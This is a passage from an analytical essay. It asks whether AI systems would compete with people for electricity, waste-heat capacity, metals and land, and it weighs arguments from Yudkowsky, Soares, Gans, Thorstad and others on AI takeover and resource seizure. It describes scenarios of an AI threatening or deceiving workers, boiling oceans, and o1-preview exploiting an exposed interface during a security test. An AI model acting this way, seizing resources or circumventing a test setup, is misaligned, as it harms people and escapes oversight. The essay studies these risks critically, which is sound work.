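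Campaigners sometimes overstate how much water data centres use. The Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, a statement signed by more than 100 organisations, puts it at millions of litres a day, equal to the needs of hundreds of thousands of homes. A home uses between a few hundred and about a thousand litres a day, so 5 million litres, for example, would supply roughly 5,000 to 15,000 homes. That is still a lot in a dry district, and, as with electricity, the local supply matters more than any world total.

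Data centre buildings need little land, a few square kilometres for a very large site, but their power supply can need much more. A solar farm in a sunny place yields about 10 watts per square metre of site, averaged over day and night. A data centre that draws 1 GW around the clock would therefore need a solar farm of about 100 square kilometres, plus storage for the night. Powering all the world's data centres this way would take about 5,500 square kilometres, or 0.004% of the Earth's land.

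In all these cases the competitor is a company, and no AI agent with its own goals is in ERCOT's queue. The companies buy their electricity, and the governor of Texas was able to delay them with a letter.

### The planet's heat balance

Building more power stations can end a shortage of them, but it does not raise the limit set by waste heat. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only by getting hotter.

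The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate. A surface at temperature T radiates

F = σT⁴

watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and T is in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). This is the formula for an ideal radiator, which is close enough here.

Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the other numbers needed. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,370 watts per square metre (W/m²), measured face-on. The planet intercepts it as a disc but has the surface of a sphere, which is four times as large, so the average is about 342 W/m². It reflects 31% of that and absorbs 236 W/m². In a steady state it must radiate as much as it absorbs:

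σT⁴ = 236, so T = 254 K, or −19 °C.

This is the Earth's temperature as seen from space. The surface averages 288 K, or 15 °C, because greenhouse gases stop much of its radiation from escaping.

Now let machines release an extra q watts per square metre, from a source other than sunlight. The planet warms by ΔT until it radiates the extra heat too:

σ(T + ΔT)⁴ = 236 + q.

When q is small, this gives ΔT ≈ q / (4σT³), or about q / 3.7. One extra watt per square metre therefore warms the Earth by 0.27 °C. More detailed climate models give about 0.3 °C.

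That leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Climate scientists usually express the combined effect as the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide. Doubling it has the same effect as adding about 3.9 W/m² of heat, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of the eventual warming is 3 °C. That is about 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre, with a likely range of 0.6 to 1.0 °C. The full warming would take centuries because the deep ocean warms slowly.

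The Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so 1 W/m² over the whole surface is 510 terawatts (TW). People now use about 20 TW of energy of every kind, or 0.04 W/m², which is enough to warm the planet by about 0.03 °C with feedbacks. Human activity as a whole, mostly through greenhouse gases, has an effect nearer 3 W/m². For now, the carbon dioxide from a data centre's power supply matters far more to the climate than the heat from its computers.

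Freitas estimated that human technology could safely release at most about 10¹⁵ watts of heat, and called this a fairly liberal estimate. By the figures above, that is about 2 W/m², which would cause roughly 0.5 °C of warming without feedbacks and 1.5 °C with them. Shared among ten billion people, it would allow 100 kilowatts per person, about forty times the present average.

The planet's capacity to shed heat at a tolerable temperature is thus a rival resource. If AI systems used 90% of Freitas's limit, people would have to live within the remaining 10% or accept a hotter planet. Unlike most resources in this dispute, this capacity hardly grows, however long people have to adjust.

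### How far away the limit is

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. Reaching 510 TW would take about a 9,200-fold increase, or a little over thirteen doublings. The table shows how long it would take to reach that level, and two levels in between, at the 2025 growth rate and at one doubling a year.

| Data-centre power reaches | Doublings from 2025 | At 17% a year | At one doubling a year |
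|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 TW (the world's electricity use in 2025) | 5.9 | 26 years | 6 years |
| 20 TW (all present human energy use) | 8.5 | 38 years | 8–9 years |
| 510 TW (1 W/m² over the Earth) | 13.2 | 58 years | 13 years |

If AI sites alone kept growing at 50% a year from their smaller base, they would reach 510 TW in about 25 years.

The newest and largest AI data centres have grown faster than one doubling a year. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built sites by satellite, and their estimated capacity grew tenfold in two years to reach 17 GW in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. However, they started from under 2 GW, and a small total can double quickly. The IEA expects all data centres together to take until 2030 to double once.

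The table is a calculation, not a forecast. Long before the thirteenth doubling, data centres would need more electricity than the world now generates. At one doubling a year, builders would have to add about half as much power in the sixth year alone as the world uses today. People would feel the competition for power stations, fuel and equipment decades before they felt the heat, or years before on the faster schedule.

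### Which power stations add heat

The heat limit applies only to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth. Sunlight falling on a field turns into heat. If a solar panel catches it first and powers a computer, the energy still ends up as heat.

A solar panel changes how much sunlight the ground reflects. Grassland that receives an average of 200 W/m² and reflects 20% of it absorbs 160 W/m². A dark panel there might reflect only 10% and absorb 180 W/m², turning 40 of that into electricity. Once a computer has used the electricity, all 180 W/m² has become heat, which is 20 more than before, or half a watt of added heat for each watt of electricity. The added heat can be close to zero over a dark lake, but it can exceed the electricity generated in a bright desert, which reflects a third or more of its sunlight. Wind and water power also draw on solar energy that would have become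 heat anyway.

Nuclear fission and fusion heat the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in uranium and hydrogen almost indefinitely. A station that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts to the Earth for every watt it delivers, so the heat from AI running on such stations would reach 1 W/m² one or two doublings earlier than the table shows. Power beamed down from orbit also adds heat, because the satellites collect sunlight that would have missed the planet. It adds only a little more than one watt per watt delivered, since most of the losses stay in space. Putting the computers in orbit too would add almost no heat to the Earth, which might give an AI a reason to leave the planet alone. Freitas thought that only expansion into space could avoid the limit permanently.

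Solar power on the ground avoids much of the heat but needs land. At 10 watts per square metre, 510 TW would take 51 million square kilometres, which is a third of all land and slightly more than all current farmland. An AI that stayed within the heat limit this way would compete with people for the land that grows their food.

### Could an AI's power stations boil the oceans?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superhuman AI would end up with strange goals and channel resources towards them, even without malice. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their comparison with orangutans, whose forests people cut down for the land. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that an AI's power stations could give off enough heat to boil the oceans.

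The heat balance gives a rough estimate of the power needed to heat the Earth's surface to 100 °C. A surface at 15 °C radiates 390 W/m², of which 236 W/m², or 61%, escapes to space. A surface at 100 °C radiates about 1,100 W/m². If 61% still escaped, the planet would lose 664 W/m², and machines would have to supply the roughly 430 W/m² that sunlight doesn't. Over the whole Earth that is 2.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is about 11,000 times present human energy use, or the power use of today's data centres doubled 22 times.

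That is probably too high, because a hotter atmosphere would hold much more water vapour. Calculations suggest that a very wet atmosphere can send only about 280 to 300 W/m² to space, however warm the sea beneath it gets. If sunlight and machines together supplied more than that, the surface would keep heating until the oceans had evaporated. The Earth already absorbs 236 W/m², so another 50 or so might be enough to cause this. That is 2.6 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 1,300 times present energy use, and 19 doublings away. Clouds make the threshold uncertain.

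A shortage of fuel would not prevent it. Seawater contains a little deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can undergo fusion, and the deuterium in one kilogram of seawater holds enough energy to boil away about 4,000 kilograms. But nobody has built a fusion power station. If the 50 W/m² estimate is right, ground-based solar power could not supply enough heat even in principle, because panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the Earth's surface would otherwise reflect, which is only about 23 W/m².

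Even with enough power, boiling away the oceans would take at least 500 years at the higher power level and more than 4,000 at the lower one. Heating all the seawater to 100 °C and turning it to steam takes about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules.

So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that physics permits it, provided the AI uses fusion or some other source that adds heat and nothing stops it through some 19 doublings. But people would die before it reached that stage. Ten watts per square metre, a fifth of the lower threshold, would eventually warm the Earth by about 8 °C, more than it has warmed since the last ice age. Harvests would fail across much of the world, and in the hottest and most humid regions people could not survive outdoors on some days.

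An AI might have only weak reasons of its own to keep the planet cool. Present-day chips fail or slow down at around 100 °C, but an AI that could build thousands of times more power stations than now exist could presumably also design chips that tolerate heat. Power stations lose efficiency in hot surroundings, but the loss is modest. An ideal heat engine running at 800 K converts 64% of its heat into work on today's Earth and would convert 53% if its surroundings were at 100 °C.

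An AI could also cool the planet by blocking sunlight. Freitas ruled out giant sunshades as a way round the heat limit because they would devastate plant life, but this would not deter an AI that had no interest in keeping plants alive. Blocking all sunlight would let machines release 236 W/m², some 6,000 times present human energy use, without warming the Earth. The oceans would stay liquid, but people would starve because crops could not grow.

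## Metals, minerals and the industry that supplies them

Power stations and computers are mostly metal, so an AI that wanted more of either would need more metal. Power lines use aluminium cables on steel towers, and generators and transformers contain copper windings. Batteries contain lithium, usually with iron and phosphorus or with nickel, manganese and cobalt. A robot needs much the same materials as a car: steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics. Its motors usually contain magnets made with two rare earth elements, neodymium and a little dysprosium. Chips are mainly silicon with metal wiring. The IEA also lists minor metals that high-tech industries depend on, including gallium, germanium, tantalum, tungsten and tin.

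### The metals in a one-gigawatt data centre

S&P Global estimates that an AI training data centre in China contains 47 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, and a cryptocurrency data centre 21 tonnes (reported by Andy Home in his Reuters column *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*). At 47 tonnes per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site needs 47,000 tonnes, about 0.2% of the 23 million tonnes that the world's mines produced in 2025 (Flanagan, *Copper*, US Geological Survey, 2026).

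Figures for other metals are harder to find, so most of the table below rests on assumptions. The steel figure is a deliberately high guess. The aluminium figure covers 100 kilometres of high-voltage line that can carry a gigawatt. The lithium figure covers a battery that could run the site through a 14-hour night on stored solar power, at 0.1 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour.

| Material | Quantity for one gigawatt (tonnes) | World output in a recent year (tonnes) | Share |
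|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 47,000 | 23 million | 0.2% |
| Steel | 200,000 | 1.9 billion | 0.01% |
| Aluminium, for the line | 660 | about 70 million | 0.001% |
| Lithium, for the battery | 1,400 | 240,000 | 0.6% |
| Silicon, in the AI processors | 1.4 | several million | negligible |

The silicon figure is small because chips are tiny. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes a server with eight AI processors that draws about 12 kilowatts. A gigawatt would run about 83,000 of these servers, or about 670,000 processors. About 60 large processors fit on one silicon wafer, so the 670,000 processors would need about 11,000 wafers, each weighing roughly 130 grams.

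One data centre makes little difference to the world's metal supply, but companies are building many. Morgan Stanley forecast that data centres would use 740,000 tonnes of copper in 2026, about 2.1% of demand (SMM, *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand*, 2026). S&P Global expects world copper demand to rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, with AI infrastructure adding 2 million tonnes, about a seventh of the growth (The Energy Year, *Copper demand to jump 50% by 2040 as AI reshapes energy use*, 2026).

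S&P Global's *'Substantial Shortfall' in Copper Supply Widens* (2026) projects that supply will fall 10 million tonnes short of demand by 2040. Buyers cannot use more copper than is supplied, so in practice the price would rise until they wanted less or suppliers produced more.

Data-centre builders would probably not be the ones to cut back. Binder puts the full cost of a server, including its share of the building and power equipment, at $425,000, so a gigawatt site would cost about $35 billion. Copper reached a record $14,500 a tonne in January 2026, according to *The world's top 10 biggest copper mines* (2026). Even at that price, the site's copper would cost $680 million, or 2% of the total. Tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the price of a car, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

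The record price is weak evidence that AI has already made copper scarce. Expected AI demand helped raise the price, but so did supply problems. Flanagan reports that analysts attributed the 2025 rise in US prices mainly to uncertainty over tariffs.

### Why plentiful metals can still run short

Average rock near the surface of the continents contains about 30 parts per million of copper. The top kilometre of the world's land therefore holds roughly 12 trillion tonnes, about 12,000 times the 980 million tonnes that Flanagan lists as reserves. Reserves are the part of known deposits that companies could mine profitably today. They would last 43 years at the present rate of mining, but they grow when prospectors find more copper or higher prices make poorer deposits worth mining. Flanagan also gives 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits, including the reserves, and an estimated 3.5 billion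 tonnes in undiscovered deposits.

Mining costs depend heavily on ore grade, the share of metal in the rock. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% now, so miners must crush 200 tonnes of ore to get one tonne of metal. Because halving the grade doubles the amount of rock to crush, Binder assumes that the equipment needed per tonne of copper is inversely proportional to the grade. He estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would push miners to ore of about 0.37%, which would require 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne, and that a fivefold increase would push them to 0.25%, which would require twice as much.

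In ore with more than about 0.1% copper, the copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can float away from the crushed rock. In ordinary rock, which contains less than that, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and a refinery would have to break those crystals down chemically. Binder cites an estimate that this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Most of the 12 trillion tonnes is in such rock.

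Iron and aluminium have no such barrier, and Binder expects mining them to need only about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy ten times as large. Aluminium can replace copper in many uses. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current, but weighs half as much. However, smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. The electricity that a one-gigawatt data centre uses in a year could produce some 580,000 tonnes of aluminium, nearly 1% of world output. So a data centre may compete with metal users more through the electricity it uses than through the metal it contains.

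The supply of some minor metals is harder to expand. Miners get nearly all cobalt as a by-product of copper and nickel, so a higher cobalt price does little to increase supply. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths, and getting enough of it for five or ten times as many magnets would mean mining far more of the others than buyers want. However, some batteries contain no cobalt, and motors can avoid dysprosium by using weaker magnets or none.

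New mines also take more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production, the IEA calculated in 2021, and most of that time is spent on exploration and studies before construction begins. Refining can be a bottleneck too, because it is concentrated in a few countries. By Flanagan's figures, China mined 8% of the world's copper in 2025 but refined 48%. A government that controls refineries can create a shortage even when plenty of ore remains in the ground. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) warns about this kind of risk.

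### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

The clearest case so far of AI taking supplies from other buyers involves memory chips, which don't depend on any scarce element. Phones, laptops and AI servers all use DRAM, the memory that holds data while a processor works on it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips. Micron has said high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to hold the same amount of data.

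At that ratio, the switch takes more memory from other buyers than it gives to AI customers. Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers, each of which can yield three units of ordinary memory or one unit of high-bandwidth memory. If it switches 20 wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, AI customers gain 20 units and other buyers lose 60.

As AI orders surged in 2025, memory manufacturers shifted production to fill them. In December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger, faster-growing customers. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated in February 2026 that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would nearly double in one quarter. The same month another firm, IDC, forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by about 13%, or some 160 million phones, in 2026, largely because of memory costs.

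AI demand was only one cause, since manufacturers had also cut investment after a glut in 2022 and 2023. But both kinds of memory come from the same factories, and a new factory takes years to build, so AI customers could get more only if other buyers got less. As with electricity, companies bought the memory.

### An AI's dependence on human industry

AI depends on other people's factories. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, using parts from hundreds of suppliers. Saville (2026), in a self-published essay, traces data-centre hardware back to computer-controlled cutting machines in ordinary workshops and argues that these workshops are short of operators.

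This suggests an AI would harm itself by seizing resources from people. If it killed or drove away the miners, engineers and repair crews, it would keep the existing computers but lose the means to replace them. If 9% of its processors failed each year, roughly the rate of faults Meta reported while training its Llama 3 model in 2024, half would be gone in a little over seven years. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, because gas-fired power stations need a constant supply of fuel and nobody would repair power lines after storms.

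Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a broader criticism in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025). He argues that fears about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do the intellectual work people do, rest on several mistakes. One is assuming that superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited physical power. An AI that designed a better copper mine would still need a way to dig the copper.

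He is right, and his point counts strongly against stories in which an AI takes over the physical world within days of becoming clever. It counts less against slower forms of competition, because an AI could take resources from people if it controlled enough machines, or enough people who run machines. An AI that had seized a mine could pay, deceive or threaten the miners to keep them working. Because it needed their work, it would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to respect their ownership of the copper. It would have no such reason to protect people whose work it didn't need.

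AI's dependence on human suppliers could also end. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every job that people can do remotely could also operate robots. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can already do skilled physical work under a competent operator. He also expects robots to be cheap. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If robots could also mine the ore, run the factories and build more robots, an AI could keep operating without human suppliers.

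Nobody has built such a system. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output across all categories doubles about every three years. Production of humanoid robots is still small. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, which is about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise.

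### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described how robots building robots could transform the economy in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages. First, AI would tell people with little training how to do skilled physical jobs. Robots would then replace these workers, and fully automated factories could build copies of themselves, including the robots, about once a year using existing physical technology. In the last stage, very small machines of the kind Freitas studied would shorten the doubling time to days or weeks.

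The estimate for the middle stage has the best support, because Binder has since checked it against US government data on what nearly 400 industries buy from one another. His method finds the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. In simplified form, the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where x is the yearly output of each industry. Ax is the material and power that production uses up, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. K is the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, so gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g.

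Suppose a single industry uses up $0.50 of materials and wears out $0.05 of equipment for each $1 of goods it produces, and needs $0.75 of equipment to produce $1 of goods a year. Its growth rate g then satisfies 1 = 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.75g, so g = 0.6 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or about 14 months.

Binder added the costs of automation one at a time. These are his results for factories that run day and night with realistic breaks for maintenance:

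| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 0.32 | 26 months |

Minerals hardly slow growth in this calculation because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Energy matters more. Binder estimates that oil would run short after one or two doublings, and an economy run entirely on solar power with four-hour batteries, at projected 2030 costs, would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79. A two-year delay before construction takes effect, with no delay for equipment, would reduce the rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

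These doubling times apply to an economy already devoted to building machines. Starting from today's industries, Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He expects the prices of physical goods to rise before they fall, because investors would at first outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers.

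For robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years, as he forecasts, manufacturers would have to supply far more reducers than Epoch AI thinks they now can. His method can miss such shortages because one figure for a whole industry can hide a single part or machine that is much harder to make than the rest. However, the calculation also leaves out any technical progress beyond automation itself, which could make growth faster.

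Binder has shown fairly convincingly that industry's needs for materials and equipment would allow output to double every year or two without human labour. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Governments could prohibit it, but Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed robot labour would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

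### When copper would run short

How soon a growing robot economy would run into mineral limits depends mostly on its doubling time. Binder estimates that people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper in all, nearly all of it still in use. Suppose a robot economy starts with 1% of that, 8 million tonnes, and always needs copper in proportion to its size. If its doubling time is D years, then after t years its machines contain

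C = 8 × 2^(t/D)

million tonnes. To keep growing, it needs new copper at a rate of C × ln 2 / D million tonnes a year. The table compares this with the 23 million tonnes that mines now produce each year and the 980 million tonnes of reserves.

| Doubling time | New copper needed at the start (million tonnes a year) | Needs all of today's mine output after | Has used as much as today's reserves after |
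|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 | 22 years | 35 years |
| 2 years | 2.8 | 6 years | 14 years |
| 1 year | 5.5 | 2 years | 7 years |
| 1 month | 67 | at once | 7 months |

If the robot economy doubled every five years, there would be time to find deposits and open mines even at the current pace. If it doubled every year, it would need every tonne from existing mines after two years, while people still wanted copper for houses and cars. New mines would have to open several times faster than they do now. Robots might manage this, since most of the 16 years it takes to open a mine is spent before construction, but they would also have to expand refineries, railways and power supplies at the same speed.

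More copper ore in the ground would not delay the limit for long. Today's reserves would allow about seven doublings. Flanagan's estimate of all the copper in identified and undiscovered deposits is about five times as large, which would allow just over nine. After that, the robots would have to use much less copper per machine, mostly by switching to aluminium, or get copper from scrap, the seabed or ordinary rock. They could also take the 800 million tonnes already in people's wiring, vehicles and machines, which is a richer source than any mine. But with a one-year doubling time, that would last less than a year at the rate they would then need copper.

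## Would an AI leave people their share?

An AI that could use the copper in people's wiring might still leave it there, though Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it would not. His best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares (2023) quotes the line in *But why would the AI kill us?* and defends it at more length. He argues that an AI entirely indifferent to people and all other sentient life would kill people, mostly by using up what they live on.

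Burning the biosphere for energy would let the AI do whatever it was doing a little sooner. A Dyson sphere, which surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, would cut off the light that living things need. Soares adds a reason unrelated to resources: people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first.

Set out in steps, the case for seizure has four premises:

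1. More matter and energy would always serve the AI's goal.
2. The AI could take them even if people resisted.
3. What people hold is worth more to the AI than it would cost to take.
4. Nothing in the AI's goals, and no bargain, gives it a reason to abstain.

Let V be what the human share is worth to the AI, C the cost of taking it, and W anything else the AI would lose by taking it, such as a trade it valued or people it cared about. The AI takes the share when

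V > C + W.

If more resources always help, V is above zero. If the AI is strong enough, it can bear C. If it is indifferent to people and has no use for a bargain with them, W is zero, and any V larger than C is enough reason to take people's share.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Some goals need only limited resources. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, shows that an AI will take everything only if it would still gain from the last unit of resources. If it has enough before then, it will leave something for people. An AI that made paperclips by present methods would need metal and machinery but not soil. It would have a use for everything only after learning to make paperclips from almost anything.

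Bostrom answered that an AI with a limited goal might keep checking whether it had really succeeded. Yudkowsky (2024) adds three arguments in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. An AI that wanted few resources might build a successor that wanted more, if that was the easiest way to achieve its own goal. An AI with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that a little more energy would always help it pursue. If OpenAI's AI escaped to the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

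Yudkowsky's evidence from a real system is a computer-security test that OpenAI's o1-preview model took in 2024. The computer it was meant to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky thinks that training on hard problems produces this persistence and that companies will keep paying for more of it. The episode shows an AI getting round an obstacle in a way nobody had planned, but the model was doing its assigned task, and nothing in the account suggests that it tried to get more computers once it had the answer.

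Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing that resources would help an agent is far from showing that it will take them. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Supporting the fear of seizure would require showing that AIs will pursue power so far that people permanently lose theirs. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that evolved agents have many values rather than a single function to maximise, and that a superintelligence in an unpredictable world would have reason to keep such variety. But having many values is weak protection for others, since people have many values and have still roughly halved the total mass of the world's plants.

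Thorstad also criticises a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who imagined shuffling an agent's rewards among the states it could reach. Under most shuffles, the agent does best by going where more states remain open to it. Being switched off leaves only one state, so under most shuffles the agent does better by staying on. Thorstad adds a "Dreamland" to the model, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the agent does best under most shuffles by going there. Hardly anyone would expect a real AI to do that, so counting the shuffles under which an action is best is a poor guide to whether a trained system will take it.

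So the premise that more resources always help is not true of every AI. But the argument that an AI would seize people's share does not need that premise if at least one very capable AI has an open-ended goal that nothing else in its makeup outweighs.

### How strong the AI would have to be

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, modelled an economy without law, a "jungle", which is an idea he took from earlier economists. In the jungle, a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. An AI that is stronger than every human and always wants more therefore ends up with everything, which is nearly true by definition. The model is more informative when the AI starts with no strength and has to use resources to gain it.

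Suppose people own 100 tonnes of metal, shared equally, and the AI must spend 40y² tonnes to become stronger than a fraction y of them. Overtaking another 1% of people always brings in one tonne and never requires more than 0.8 tonnes, so the AI continues until it has overtaken everyone, taking 100 tonnes and spending 40. If it must spend 100y² tonnes instead, each further 1% beyond the halfway point requires more metal than it brings in. The AI then stops after taking 50 tonnes and spending 25, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its metal. The AI therefore takes everything only if overcoming even the strongest holders, presumably states with armies, uses less metal than they own.

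Gans assumes that an AI can become stronger only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, a paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on an AI built to accumulate power. That AI would be stronger and would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would never switch it on, and would instead stay weak and get its metal by trade. On this account, the difficulty of controlling a powerful AI protects people, because AIs face it too.

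Gans accepts that this result fails if an AI can improve itself and still keep its original goal. An AI might also run thousands of copies of itself, all with the same goal, and set them to work on weapons or persuasion. The model also doesn't rule out people switching on a power-seeking AI themselves. Companies are building more capable systems before they have solved the control problem, so an AI might take the same risk.

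Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Soares that weak AIs might kill a lot of people during a takeover. They might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or have no other way to be sure that people couldn't hurt them. A very powerful AI, he thought, could guard against people using almost none of its resources. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, added that assigning several superintelligent guards to every human would not take many resources even compared with keeping that human fed. If they are right, Soares's point that people could build a rival AI matters most in the early period, when the first AI is not yet secure.

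### The sunlight that reaches Earth

People who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone often point out how big the solar system is. Sunlight is a convenient example because the shares are easy to calculate. At Earth's distance d, the Sun's light covers a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. With both distances in metres, Earth's share is

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

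or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that collected all the other sunlight and left Earth this much would give up, over a whole year, what the Sun puts out in 14 thousandths of a second.

Yudkowsky replies that an owner won't necessarily give away a share just because it is small. The same fraction of $170 billion, which he gives as the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. The energy is also large in absolute terms. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, about three million times the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025.

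Readers objected that Arnault does give to charity, about $100 million by one estimate, and that people would only be asking an AI to let them keep what they already had. These objections concern what Arnault, or an AI, might care about. Yudkowsky's narrower point was that an owner who doesn't care has no reason to give up even a tiny amount, and he is right about that. The solar system is so large that an AI would lose little by sparing people, but that doesn't give it a reason to spare them. An AI that had a reason could do so even in a much smaller solar system. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight falling on Earth.

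Leaving a gap for sunlight would not be enough to save the Earth, because the collectors would also give off heat. A swarm of them inside Earth's orbit would radiate about as much power as the Sun does now, as infrared. Without a gap, Earth would be dark but, contrary to what Soares expects, would not freeze unless the AI stored the energy, sent it elsewhere or took the Sun apart. With a gap, Earth would get its usual sunlight plus about 340 watts per square metre of infrared. By the earlier estimate for waste heat, an extra 50 watts per square metre might be enough to boil the oceans away. The AI would therefore also have to aim its waste heat away from Earth. This might take few resources too, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to do it.

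### Room in space and the nearest resources

If resources in space are better as well as more plentiful, an AI might not bother with Earth's. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, begins with an experiment from 1934. The biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled organism *Paramecium* in a flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi expects AIs and people to compete for land in the same way, with solar panels displacing farms, unless they live in different places. Trees shade out grass, but grass survives high on mountains, where trees cannot grow. Bardi thinks a similar "treeline" could separate AIs from people.

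Bardi estimates that 30% to 40% of ice-free land is poor for solar panels but decent for people, mainly because it is cloudy or far from the equator. An AI short of minerals would put its panels in deserts first and then in orbit. A panel in space, with no night or cloud, receives about seven times the average sunlight at the best sites on Earth. People would keep the temperate and polar regions, but Bardi expects AIs to mine whatever ore is left, so the human population would be smaller and would rely on simpler technology and materials recycled from the ruins.

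The comparison with a treeline is weak in one respect, because trees can't live above the treeline but solar panels still work under cloud. At a sunny site, panels typically generate as much energy as was used to make them within a year or two, and they last for 25 years or more. Even a panel that produced half as much would be worth building once the AI had filled the better sites, so cloud would delay its use of people's land rather than rule it out.

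*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a forum post by a pseudonymous author, goes further than Bardi. It argues that the economies of people and of a superintelligence would separate completely and exist in parallel, with so little contact that to later generations it might seem as if the superintelligence had never happened. This requires the AI to have no use for what people hold, or to find that taking it isn't worth the trouble. Soares answers that an AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, because it can use both. An indifferent AI would consider only whether the biosphere yields more energy than is spent collecting it.

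The AI would also start on Earth, and people's resources would be worth most to it at the beginning, before it had alternatives. By the carbon figures used earlier, burning all living things would release about 2.4 × 10²² joules. The Sun emits that much in 60 millionths of a second, so an AI that already had the Sun would gain almost nothing from it. But it is also nearly 40 years of present human energy use, which would be a large gain for an AI that still ran on ordinary power stations. The AI would also first need mines, refineries and power lines that people already use.

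How long that period lasts depends on how hard it is to get into space. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules. A solar panel that produces 100 watts per kilogram would generate that much energy in about a week, or in a year if the rocket used 50 times the minimum. So energy is not much of a barrier, but an AI would still have to build the rockets and panels, at first from materials mined on Earth.

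Resources in space may not draw an AI away from what people need, either. Taylor (2025), in *on eating the sun*, points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. An AI could mine asteroids without harming people, but the Sun, which people depend on, would offer far more material.

### A slight concern for people

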